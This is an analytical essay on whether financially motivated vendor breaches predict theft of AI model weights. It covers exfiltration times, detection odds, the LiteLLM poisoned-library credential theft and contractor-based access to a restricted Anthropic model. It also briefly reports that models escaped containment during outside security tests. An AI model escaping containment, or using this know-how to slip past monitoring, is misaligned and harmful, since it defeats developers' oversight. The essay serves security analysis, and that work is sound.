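# Whether financially motivated vendor breaches predict risks to AI model weights

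## What is being compared, and what would a prediction be?

A vendor breach is an intrusion that reaches a company's data through another firm that works for it, such as a payroll processor, a call centre or a cloud host. Criminals have made money this way for years, mostly from customer records that they can sell, use for fraud or hold for ransom. AI developers, meaning the companies that train their own leading models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among them), also hand work to outside firms, and they own model weights, which are rarer than customer lists. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Anyone who wants to forecast one therefore has to use evidence from other kinds of incident, and criminal vendor breaches are an obvious candidate.

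### Weights, and what a copy is good for

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model makes fewer mistakes, and after that they stay fixed. To answer a question, a computer turns the question into numbers, runs these through the layers, combining them with the weights at each step, and converts the result back into words. The computer doesn't need the training data or the machines on which the developer trained the model.

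A copy of a leading model's weights is worth much more than it costs to use. Developing such a system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. RAND (2024), an American policy research institute that studied how to keep weights secure, lists only two things a thief would need besides the weights. One is computing power, which RAND priced at the time at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The other is the model's architecture, the plan of its layers, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and which a thief might work out from their structure. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising weights in the memory of AI chips, notes that a competitor with a copy could serve the model to customers at negligible marginal cost. The largest models fill terabytes and need data-centre hardware, so only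 someone who owns or can rent that hardware could run a stolen copy.

A thief also escapes the developer's supervision. Ordinary customers send their requests to machines that the developer controls, so the developer can refuse a request, watch for abuse or close the account. The developer can't do any of this when someone else runs a stolen copy. Many safeguards are built into the weights, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that an adversary could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version. The developer also can't recall a copy once others have it.

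Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude 4, the developer keeps the weights secret and sells access through an app or a programming interface. Only closed models' weights are worth stealing, since, as RAND points out, there is no value in guarding particular copies of something already public. A report that intruders found weights on a company's servers therefore means little until we know which model they belonged to.

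Two related practices do not involve stealing the weights. In LLMjacking, criminals use stolen credentials (passwords, keys or tokens) to exploit or resell someone else's paid access to a language model. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a second, which copies some of the second model's abilities. RAND counts distillation among the ways to attack a model's weights, but it requires only the model's outputs, which any paying customer can get without breaching a supplier.

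### Who counts as a vendor

A vendor is any outside firm or contractor that a company gives access to its data or systems. OpenAI publishes a list of the vendors that process its business customers' data, which included nineteen outside firms in July 2026. Six supply cloud infrastructure (Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras). Snowflake warehouses data, TaskUs and Accenture handle customer support and review flagged content, and Okta provides the login service.

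The list leaves out the many vendors that never touch customer data. Anthropic's training data comes partly from data-labelling services and paid contractors, according to company documentation reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. Outside specialists also test models before and after release. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that all three developers had used the same testing firm.

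Only some of this work involves the model's weights. A content reviewer at TaskUs needs samples of flagged conversations and a data labeller needs the data, but neither needs the model's files. A cloud host can't run a model unless the weights are on its machines. Anthropic uses several cloud providers to process customer data. *CloakLM* contrasts training, which tends to happen on purpose-built, tightly controlled clusters, with inference, the everyday running of a finished model, which is spread across rented chips and shared data centres in many places. So weights end up on other companies' premises largely because developers sell access to their models. Inference providers, firms that only run models for customers, hold the weights of every model they run.

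### The inference, and three things it might mean

The argument under test is that criminals keep reaching large companies' customer data through vendors, and AI developers also use many vendors, so their model weights are at risk by the same path.

The evidence supports both premises. In 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ got into Okta through one of Okta's own vendors and from there, according to RAND, gained access to 366 companies. Okta is now on OpenAI's list. But the argument is missing a step between getting into a vendor and obtaining the weights. It is also vague about what the breaches are supposed to predict.

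Suppose, as an analogy, that burglars in a district keep using keys taken from cleaning firms to get into offices and steal laptops. A publisher there keeps the only manuscript of an unpublished novel in an editor's office. The publisher could use the district's burglary record to predict the route (how burglars will get in), the rate (how many burglaries to expect in a year) or the loss (what they will take). The record is not equally good for all three predictions.

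Predictions about **route** need the least evidence. One well-documented case is enough to establish that a path exists, and if quite different attackers have used it, it probably doesn't depend much on their motives. RAND describes such a case, the breach of the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency. A group based in China, of the patient and well-resourced type that usually works for a state, got in with a credential stolen from a subcontractor, and the breach affected tens of millions of security-clearance records. So both spies and financially motivated attackers have got in through suppliers. But this evidence covers only initial access, and how hard it is to get from there to the asset being protected is a separate question.

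A forecast of the rate of weight theft needs a count of past incidents, a count of the firms that could have suffered one, and some reason to think that the same sort of people will be trying. Even a large number of thieves who breach vendors for money may include nobody who wants model weights. Breaches for money also tend to surface, because an extortionist has to contact the victim and stolen records turn up for sale. A spy has every reason to keep quiet, and copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states they knew of had never become public. Counts of known incidents will therefore understate attacks by the groups developers fear most, and a count of zero is weak evidence that there were none.

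The **loss** depends on what the vendor could reach and what the intruder wanted. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that a financially motivated criminal group broke into Fireworks AI, an inference provider, in October 2026. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), three customers traced exposures of their data to Fireworks. Uber's involved driver's licence data, the software company Notion's involved AI chat transcripts, and the programming tool maker Cursor's involved a store of records from its coding agents. The losses differed because each customer had left different data within the vendor's reach, so a forecaster who knew only how the intruders got in could not have said what any of the customers would lose.

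Evidence for one of these predictions is therefore not evidence for the others. A run of breaches at customer-support contractors is good evidence that attackers can get into a company through its support contractors, but it does not show that weights will be stolen as often, or that support contractors hold any weights.

### Four things that have to happen

To see where the criminal record bears on the problem and where it doesn't, it helps to break a theft into steps. For a given developer, the chance that someone steals its weights through a vendor in a given year is

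**T × V × R × E**

where T is the chance that a capable attacker tries, V the chance that the attacker gets into a vendor, R the chance that the vendor's access leads to the weights, and E the chance that a usable copy gets out. Each factor is conditional on the ones before it: V is the chance of getting in *given* that someone capable is trying, R assumes that the attacker is already in, and E assumes that the weights are already within reach. Under that reading the formula is simply the rule for the probability that several events all happen. It does not require the steps to be independent of one another.

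**T (the attempt)** is, for the publisher, the chance that somebody this year both wants the novel and has the skill to get it. A district can have many burglars and nobody who meets both conditions. For weights, T depends on what a stolen model is worth to a criminal or a government, and on what else they could do with the same effort.

**V, the vendor.** V is the chance that a thief who wants the manuscript gets hold of a cleaning firm's keys, whether by theft, by a trick or by taking a job there. An office that employs several cleaning firms has more sets of keys in circulation, and the thief needs only the set held by the most careless firm. Past burglaries are an imperfect guide to V, because a burglar who tries every door in the street and robs whoever forgot to lock up behaves differently from one who has picked a single building and will keep coming back to it.

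**R, the reach,** covers what the vendor's own credentials open and the further steps an intruder could take from there. The cleaners' keys may open only the lobby and the kitchen, or they may open the editor's office or a cupboard where a spare key to the office hangs. A second, less well guarded copy of the same files raises R, and RAND lists such a copy as a weakness in its own right.

**E, the exit,** requires the thief to copy a complete and usable set of weights out of the developer's systems before losing access. RAND observes that files of several terabytes are easier to notice on their way out, which helps the developer. According to *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, the Fireworks data that intruders accessed included incomplete model weights. A network with whole layers missing does not run as the original did, and accessing a file is not yet exfiltration, which means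 copying data out of the owner's systems. On those facts, the incident is relevant to how close criminals have come, but it should not be counted as a completed theft.

A thief may come for laptops, notice the manuscript and take it, so that the attempt comes after the break-in. Such thieves also count towards T. The order of the steps changes the values of the separate factors but not their product, provided that each factor is conditional on those before it.

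RAND's scores are the closest published match to this breakdown. With help from experts, RAND rated how likely a single operation by a given class of attacker would be to carry out each type of attack. Each score combined the chance that the weakness exists, the attacker's ability to exploit it and the attacker's willingness to do so. This is sensible for planning defences, but it combines motive with opportunity, and both may differ between a criminal and a spy. RAND also assumed that the victim had the defences of an average technology company, and counted an attack as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if further attacks were needed to reach them. A high score for vendor compromise therefore cannot be used as an estimate of the whole product.

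Because the factors multiply, the total stays low if any one of them is close to zero. If vendor break-ins became twice as common, V might double, but the risk to weights would double only if T, R and E stayed the same. A wave of breaches at support contractors with no path to any model would barely change that risk. The formula also leaves out thefts that involve no vendor. RAND describes 38 ways to go after weights, from bribing an employee to an armed break-in, and vendors with access to information are one entry on that list.

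In these terms, a criminal breach of a vendor is a successful break-in, usually by someone who was not trying to get weights. Such breaches bear most directly on V, but using them to estimate V requires showing that AI developers' vendors resemble the firms in the record, and that a thief set on one target succeeds about as often as thieves who take what they find. Their relevance to T depends on whether the people who would want weights are the people who now break in for money. R and E depend on which vendors hold weights and how hard it is to move a full copy off their machines, neither of which can be learned from a count of stolen customer records.

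## How do criminals steal customer data through vendors, and what changes when the target is weights?

In May 2025 Coinbase, the largest cryptocurrency exchange in the United States, disclosed that criminals had bribed customer-support agents to copy its customers' data. The public record of this theft is unusually full because Coinbase had to report to regulators, customers sued, and several people close to the events talked to reporters. The thieves had to do five things: choose a vendor, gain access through it, find the data, copy it and turn it into money. In the formula above, the first two steps make up V, the third is R and the fourth is E. The fifth affects T, since people seldom attempt a theft like this without some idea of what they will do with the data.

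### The Coinbase case

Coinbase, an exchange that holds digital currency for its customers, began using support staff from TaskUs in 2017. TaskUs is a Texas outsourcing company that also appears on OpenAI's vendor list, and it ran a service centre for Coinbase in Indore, India. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) cites a source familiar with the wages who said TaskUs workers in India earned $500 to $700 a month. An investigator of cryptocurrency thefts told Weiss and Roberts that low pay makes support agents the weakest point in the chain because it gives them a financial reason to take a bribe.

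A TaskUs spokesperson said that a coordinated criminal campaign against Coinbase also hit other firms serving the exchange. TaskUs has an interest in spreading the blame, but an unnamed person familiar with the incident also told Weiss and Roberts that the hackers had targeted other outsourcing firms, sometimes successfully, and that the stolen data differed from firm to firm. If so, the thieves probably picked Coinbase first and then looked for a vendor that would let them in. That makes the case a better guide to weight theft than an opportunistic breach would be, since anyone after a particular model would also have a target company in mind before looking for a way in.

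In a filing with the US securities regulator, Coinbase (2025) reported that an attacker appeared to have paid several contractors or employees in support roles outside the United States to collect information from internal systems. These workers already had access to the systems for their jobs, so the attacker did not need to hack into them.

How much the agents earned from this and how many took part are in dispute. In a lawsuit against TaskUs described by Weiss (2025) in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*, the plaintiffs' lawyers allege that the thieves paid $200 a picture and that one TaskUs employee sometimes took as many as 200 pictures a day. Together those figures come to $40,000 a day, or roughly five to seven years of an agent's wages, so they can hardly both have applied for long. The lawyers also allege that team leaders and operations managers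 joined in. TaskUs rejects the allegations and says it found only two employees who stole data, although in January 2025 it laid off 226 people who worked for Coinbase in Indore.

The bribed agents could easily find the data because their support tools displayed it. According to Coinbase's public statement *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), the thieves obtained names, postal and email addresses, phone numbers, images of passports and driving licences, account balances and transaction histories. They got only the last four digits of Social Security numbers, and bank account numbers with most digits hidden. Coinbase's letter to customers, *Notice of Data Breach*, adds dates of birth. The agents also handed over some internal documents and training material, but they could not provide passwords, login codes or private keys (the secret numbers that authorise a transfer of cryptocurrency), and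 they could not move customers' money.

At least part of the copying was done with a phone. Five former TaskUs employees told Reuters that the company caught a colleague photographing her work screen (*Coinbase breach linked to customer data leak in India, sources say*, 2025). The plaintiffs' lawyers say her phone held data on more than 10,000 customers. The State of Maine's *Data Breach Notifications* lists 69,461 people affected by the whole campaign, which Coinbase puts at less than 1% of its monthly transacting customers. Photographing a screen sends nothing over the company's network, so a tool that monitors outgoing traffic would not have detected it. Coinbase's monitoring did detect agents who opened records without a business reason.

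That monitoring didn't prevent the loss. Coinbase's notice to Maine dates the breach to 26 December 2024, while the plaintiffs' lawyers date the first thefts to September. Six people told Reuters that Coinbase knew of a leak at the outsourcing company as early as January 2025, yet the notice gives the date of discovery as 11 May 2025, the day a ransom email arrived. Coinbase explains the gap in its filing by saying that it had caught and dismissed individual agents over the preceding months, but concluded only after the email that they had all been part of one campaign.

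The thieves had two ways to make money. They could call or write to customers, posing as Coinbase staff, and talk them into transferring their funds. A caller who can recite a customer's balance and recent transfers is easy to believe. They could also extort Coinbase itself, and they asked it for $20 million to keep the theft quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction.

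A person who claimed to be one of the hackers told Weiss and Roberts in messages that one team bribed the agents and gathered the data, a second team with practice in impersonation ran the scams, and the two agreed to split the proceeds. The person attributed the job to "the Comm", a loose network of people in their teens and twenties who often want attention or mischief as well as money. Two security researchers found the person credible, but nobody had definitively identified the culprits at the time. The first reported arrest came in December 2025, when Coinbase's chief executive said a former support agent was in custody in India (Bloomberg, *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack*, 2025).

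Coinbase at first estimated that the theft would cost it $180 million to $400 million. Fortune (2025) found $307 million of expenses for the theft in the company's mid-year results. In its annual report, Coinbase (2026) reported paying $311.2 million in cash during 2025 for customer reimbursements and direct legal costs. That is about $4,500 for each person whose data leaked, and more than fifteen times the ransom the thieves demanded. The total includes legal fees and leaves out any losses Coinbase did not repay, so it doesn't measure what the thieves earned. But unless legal costs made up most of it, the scams were worth far more than the ransom demand.

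### Reaching the weights

A thief who wants customer records can use almost any vendor that handles them. A second breach at Coinbase involved a different kind of vendor, the analytics firm Amplitude. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Customer Data Exposed in Vendor's Breach* (2026) reports that Coinbase acknowledged in October 2026 that customers' contact data had leaked from Amplitude. The leak included limited transaction data but no home addresses, according to 品傳媒's *Coinbase分析服務商Amplitude出事 部分用戶聯絡與交易資料外洩* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, and it also affected other Amplitude clients. Coinbase has not published the number of people affected. It rejected a figure of more than 70,000 circulating online and suggested that a chatbot had confused the incident with the 2025 breach.

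The two breaches differ in where the data was stored. TaskUs's agents logged into Coinbase's own systems and read the records there. In the Amplitude case, Coinbase found no sign of unauthorized access to its systems, which suggests that the leaked data was a copy held by Amplitude. Weights also reach outside firms mostly as copies, stored on the machines of a cloud host or an inference provider, so a thief seeking weights has few vendors worth attacking. Someone who bribed an AI developer's support contractor, as the Coinbase thieves bribed TaskUs's agents, would get customer records and would still have to find a way from there to the model.

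Bribery carries over to weights with little change, because it works on people regardless of what kind of file they can open, but there are fewer people worth bribing. TaskUs had at least 226 people on the Coinbase account in one city, and the thieves needed only a few of them. They could approach many and lost little if most said no. At a cloud host, the nearest equivalent is an administrator who controls the machines that run the model. These administrators earn much more than support agents, and each failed approach is more likely to end in a report to the security team.

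A single bribe could also yield more when the target is weights. A support agent could supply only the customer records they opened, one at a time, while an administrator with full control of the right machines could in principle reach the whole model. A weight thief might therefore offer one person the money that the Coinbase attackers spread over several, which could be enough to tempt even someone on a good salary. The Coinbase case provides no evidence on how often that would work.

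A vendor's staff also have much less reason to open weights than to open customer records. A support agent needs to see a customer's account to help the customer. Coinbase had already hidden most digits of Social Security and bank account numbers, which agents didn't need, but agents had to be able to read the rest, and they could photograph anything they could read on a screen. Hardly anyone needs to read weights, which are long runs of numbers that mean nothing to a person, and people can use a model without opening the file. RAND observes that most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to the full set, so a developer can keep the files behind an interface that resists copying, through which staff and programs send requests and receive answers.

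But the computers that run the model need all the weights in a form they can calculate with. An interface of this kind protects against the vendor's ordinary staff and intruders with stolen ordinary logins, but less so against someone who controls the machines underneath it. R is therefore close to zero for most vendors and may be high for the few that host models, so an average over all of an AI developer's vendors would describe neither group well.

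### Copying a terabyte

Photographing a screen with a phone is useless for stealing weights. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, writing them out at two characters a byte would produce two trillion characters. At 5,000 characters per photograph, a thief would need 400 million photographs, which would take about 5,500 years at 200 a day. Weights therefore have to leave as files, either on a physical drive or over a network.

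The time it takes to send stolen data over a network depends on the size of the files and the speed of the connection. If a customer record takes up 2 kilobytes, enough for contact details and a short transaction history, 100,000 records come to 200 megabytes. A trillion model weights at one byte each come to 1 terabyte, which is 5,000 times as much. Sending that terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, and about nine days at 10 megabits per second.

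| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 1 gigabit a second | Time at 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 customer records of 2 kilobytes | 200 megabytes | 1.6 seconds | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| 1 trillion weights of 1 byte | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |

The factor of 5,000 applies to plain text. Coinbase's thieves also took images of identity documents. If those came to a megabyte per customer, the data on 69,461 people would fill about 69 gigabytes, and a terabyte is only about fourteen times that. Models also vary in size, and RAND expected in 2024 that leading models would grow substantially. Transfer time grows in proportion to model size.

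Even so, 2.2 hours is not long. A gigabit a second is what many homes with a fibre connection have, and data centres have far faster links. Nine days may not be long either if nobody is looking. Size hinders a thief only where someone limits outgoing traffic, which is a defence in its own right, or watches it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, treat the watching as a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance is p, a thief who needs d days finishes unnoticed with probability

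**(1 − p)^d**

Suppose the defender has a 10% chance of noticing the theft on any given day. The thief with the fast connection then gets away 99% of the time, and the one who needs 9.3 days gets away 38% of the time. If the daily chance is 1%, the slow thief succeeds 91% of the time, and if nobody is watching, both always succeed. Both detection rates are illustrative, and a fixed daily chance is a simplification, because a defender who has missed the first three days of a theft may well be one who would miss the rest. Still, a large file and a slow connection protect a model only if there is some chance of detection. Brown and colleagues also found that weights can be compressed enough to weaken the protection from file size.

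Detecting a theft in progress helps the owner of a model more than the owner of a customer list, because part of a list is more useful to a thief than part of a model. Each customer record is usable without the others, so a thief who loses access after copying 10,000 records can still call those customers. Stopping the theft halfway may prevent less than half the harm, since a thief who can see account balances can copy the richest customers' records first. Coinbase caught and dismissed agents during the campaign, but the thieves kept the data those agents had already given them.

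A thief copying a model gets most of its value only when the copy is complete. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is far less valuable than the whole. They did not measure this, but it fits the way a network fails when layers are missing. If the defender cuts off a nine-day transfer on the sixth day, the thief has several hundred gigabytes of weights but no working model. A cloud host can therefore notice the theft late and still save the model, as long as it notices before the transfer ends, whereas Coinbase would have had to notice before the first photograph to lose nothing.

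### What the thief has afterwards

A company can make stolen passwords and access keys useless within minutes by resetting or cancelling them. Coinbase could do this with little of the data it lost, because nobody can change a date of birth or recall a photograph of a passport.

But the Coinbase thieves could make money from the records only if a customer answered the phone, believed the caller and moved funds out of a Coinbase account. Coinbase could interfere at several of those points. It warned the people whose data the agents had copied, required extra identity checks for large withdrawals from the accounts it had flagged, and showed the owners of those accounts a scam warning before they could proceed.

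A thief with a complete set of weights needs no such cooperation, and the developer has no account to freeze and cannot recall the files. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Paying a ransom would buy only a promise to delete files that the thief could have copied, as would the $20 million that Coinbase declined to pay. Criminals have practiced ways of making money from customer records, but it is much less clear how they would make any from a stolen model.

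They would also have to act quickly, because a stolen copy stays the same while the developer releases better models and other developers publish the weights of theirs. Once a free open-weight model does the same work equally well, few customers have a reason to pay a criminal for access to the stolen one. Personal records lose their value more slowly, and at different rates. An account balance may be out of date within weeks, but an impostor can use a name and date of birth for as long as the person lives.

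A stolen model keeps its abilities even as its price falls. If it could find flaws in software when it was stolen, it can still find them three years later, even if its successors find more. The model's age therefore matters most to a thief who wants to sell access in competition with the developer. It matters less to one who wants the model for a particular task, and hardly at all to one who wants to be known for having taken it. Some of these criminals already have that last motive, according to Weiss and Roberts' description of the Comm.

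## What have breaches of AI developers' suppliers exposed?

AI developers' suppliers fall into four groups by what they can access, and only one group holds model weights. Analytics firms record how people use a website or app, so they hold account details. Data-labelling firms recruit people to write and grade the examples a model learns from. They see training data and, in the instructions they give their workers, some of the developer's methods. Outside testers and partner companies with early access can send requests to a model and read its answers, often before its release, but the weights stay on machines that the developer or its cloud host controls. Cloud hosts and inference providers store the weights.

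Rival developers often share a supplier, so a single breach can expose several of them. For example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all used the same testing firm, although the "breaches" in the title of Ofonagoro's report were failures to contain models during security tests, not thefts. Between November 2025 and April 2026, outsiders did gain access through an analytics firm, a data-labelling firm and a contractor who tested models.

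### Mixpanel

OpenAI used the analytics firm Mixpanel to track visitors to the website where programmers manage their access to its models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025), hackers got into some of Mixpanel's internal systems by sending phishing text messages, which trick the reader into giving up a login or opening a harmful link. Mixpanel reports in *Our response to a recent security incident* that it discovered the campaign on 8 November 2025. It then ended all open sessions on the affected accounts and reset every employee's password.

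By 9 November Mixpanel knew that the attacker had exported a set of customer data. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers and operating systems, the websites people had come from, and account identification numbers. Most of these people used OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software call its models. In December OpenAI added that the breach also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, who had written to its help centre or logged in to the API's website. The attacker got no chats, API requests, passwords, keys or payment details.

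Neither company named the attacker. Breached.company's *The Mixpanel Breach* reports that ShinyHunters, a criminal group, began making extortion demands over the data in December. The site also says 8,000 corporate customers were exposed, whereas Mixpanel said the number was limited, so the site's attribution needs support from another source. Money is still the most likely motive for stealing such a list.

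Mixpanel told OpenAI about the incident soon after finding it, but did not share the affected dataset until 25 November, 16 days after Mixpanel learned of the export. Until then, OpenAI could not check for itself what the attacker had taken. The stolen data included names and email addresses, so the delay mainly gave the attacker a head start on phishing. If a supplier held model weights, an attacker could copy a terabyte over a slow connection in nine days, which is shorter than the same delay, so the developer would have to rely on the supplier to notice the copying and stop it.

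Mixpanel probably had a little access beyond its own databases, because analytics code usually runs inside the web pages it measures. An attacker who altered that code could have tried to capture what people typed or saw on those pages, including API keys. OpenAI found no evidence of any effect outside Mixpanel's systems. Even if such an attack had succeeded, the keys would have let the attacker use the models at a customer's expense but not get any closer to the weights.

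OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began wider security reviews of its other vendors and said it was raising its requirements for all of them.

### Mercor and the poisoned library

Mercor, a San Francisco startup, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers have included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. In March 2026 criminals stole data from Mercor after attacking two pieces of free software, neither of which would appear on an AI developer's list of vendors. Mercor used one of them.

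The chain began with Trivy, a program that scans other software for security flaws. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) dates the compromise of Trivy to 19 March. LiteLLM, a library (a reusable package of code) that connects programs to AI services from many companies, ran Trivy inside the automated system that tests and publishes its new versions. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain that all the steps of this system shared one environment, that the credentials for publishing new versions were stored there permanently, and that the system did not require a specific version of Trivy. A poisoned copy of Trivy could therefore read the credentials, and the attackers used them to publish their own versions of LiteLLM.

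They published two versions on 24 March on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's but wasn't. One version ran when a program loaded a particular part of the library. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the other ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if no program used LiteLLM.

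Most accounts give LiteLLM's own figure of about 40 minutes for how long the poisoned versions were online. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and 47,000 downloads. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the package index, gives much higher numbers: 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads, or about 780 a minute. That rate is consistent with PyPI's figures for normal traffic. It puts installations at about 1,700 a minute and estimates that 40 to 50% of them, or 680 to 850, fetch the latest version automatically. PyPI's numbers are the better ones to use because they are consistent with each other and PyPI ran the quarantine. Downloads can outnumber victims, however, since one company's automated systems may fetch the same package many times in a day.

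Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. In a letter to the people whose data it lost, the company wrote that the intruder was in some of its systems from 24 to 30 March. That seems hard to reconcile with its claim in the same letter that it quickly detected and blocked the activity.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that a hacking group called TeamPCP planted the code in LiteLLM, and that Lapsus$, the extortion group behind the 2022 Okta breach, later claimed to have Mercor's data. Lapsus$ put the data up for auction. It was unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, but researchers at the security firm Wiz believed the two groups had recently begun to work together. Akamai, an internet security company, reports that a ransomware group named Vect also announced a partnership with TeamPCP. These reports are consistent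 with a business in which one group collects credentials in bulk and others make money from them.

The size and contents of the theft are much less certain than the route:

| | What Lapsus$ or people suing Mercor allege | What Mercor has confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | About 4 terabytes | The intruder downloaded data; no total given |
| Contents | 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents | Sensitive information about some of its experts |
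| People affected | More than 40,000 | A "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts |

The two counts of people can both be right, because 40,000 is 0.8% of five million. The 4-terabyte total has weaker support. The Next Web presents it as Mercor's own finding but attributes the breakdown to court filings and the hackers' claims, and Mercor gives no total in its letter or its closing statement of June. Lapsus$ evidently had some data, because it published samples that appeared to include workplace messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. But as an extortionist it had reason to exaggerate how much it took, and the lawsuits against Mercor give the company reason to describe its losses narrowly.

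If the claim is true, it is evidence about E, the chance that a large set of files gets out. It would mean that a supplier to several leading AI developers failed to stop criminals from copying 4 terabytes, four times the size of a model with a trillion one-byte weights. Copying that much in seven days takes an average of about 53 megabits a second, a speed many home connections reach. But Mercor isn't a cloud host, and a firm that stores interview videos has less reason to watch its outgoing traffic than one that stores closed models.

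Developers were worried about what Mercor knew of their methods. The Next Web, citing Wired, reports that the thieves may have obtained companies' criteria for choosing training data, their labelling instructions and their training strategies. A competitor could use such information to build a better model without the weights. No developer has confirmed losing it. Mercor (2026) described the effect on customers' information as "very limited", because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. If that description is accurate, Mercor did not have access to those customers' data even before the breach.

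Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI opened an inquiry but kept its current projects running, and Anthropic had made no public comment by early April. Meta later ended the relationship, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Mercor said in June that all frontier labs had increased their work with it, which can't be true if Meta counts as a frontier lab. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July Mercor was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion. Losing a large customer evidently did not ruin the company, so other suppliers may conclude that they can survive a breach too.

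There is no report that anyone obtained weights from Mercor, and a firm that makes training data has little need to hold any. The poisoned library is more troubling than the loss at Mercor, because the code collected the same kinds of credentials on every machine it reached. On a cloud server, those could have included keys to stored model files. Unlike the Coinbase thieves, who seem to have chosen their target in advance, these attackers took keys from whoever installed the package and could decide afterwards which were worth using.

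### The Discord group and Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About fifty organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, got access for defensive work. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced.

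The group met in a private Discord channel, where members hunted for information about unreleased AI models. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's explanation of how they got in. One person had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models for another company, and through that company had permission to use Anthropic's models and testing software. The group then guessed the new model's online location from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. If that account is right, the contractor's permission cannot have been limited to particular models, because access would then have been denied even after a correct guess.

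The members' contact said that they wanted to play with new models and did not intend to cause harm. The members did not mention money to Bloomberg. They asked Mythos for things like simple websites and gave it no cybersecurity tasks, partly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. They also claimed access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, so the claim of access is well supported. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It had found no evidence that the access went beyond that environment or affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

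The group was able to use a model, but nobody has reported that it obtained the weights. Anthropic could therefore still look for unusual requests and withdraw the contractor's permission. The group could have saved the model's answers and used them for distillation, but there is no sign that it did. In the formula's terms, the group succeeded at V, but it reached an interface to the model rather than the weights. Reaching the weights would have taken a different and probably much harder attack.

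Using Mythos could have been dangerous even without a copy of its weights. Anthropic had restricted the model because of what people could do with it, and a criminal or spy with the contractor's access could have asked it to find flaws in a bank's software. A few weeks of access may be nearly as useful for that as having the weights.

Giving many partners early access also means that many people can share it. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access, and thought a leak was almost inevitable. He also told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, that if a random online forum could get in, China must have done so already. This argument is weaker, because the forum had a member with valid permission. Its success shows that people with permission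 can misuse it, but not how easily outsiders without permission, even skilled ones, could get in.

### Did the Mercor breach help the group find Mythos?

Bloomberg's source said the Mercor breach had exposed details of the format that Anthropic used for its models. If the group got the format from that breach, a financially motivated theft helped it gain access to a restricted model a week or two later, even though the group itself had no interest in money.

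The claim rests on one unnamed person, who appears from Bloomberg's description to be the contractor. That person was well placed to know how the group made its guess, but also had a reason to name another source, since a contractor who passed on confidential details would be in more trouble than one who used details already circulating. The screenshots and the demonstration prove that the group could use Mythos, but not where the group learned the format.

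Bloomberg's wording is also cautious. Slashdot and a forum post by Tymoteusz quote slightly different versions, but in both, the source reportedly added that the breach revealed such details. The group could still have learned them elsewhere. Someone who evaluated Anthropic's models for a living might know from daily work how the company named them. The group also ran bots that searched public websites, including the code-sharing site GitHub, for details that Anthropic and others had left exposed.

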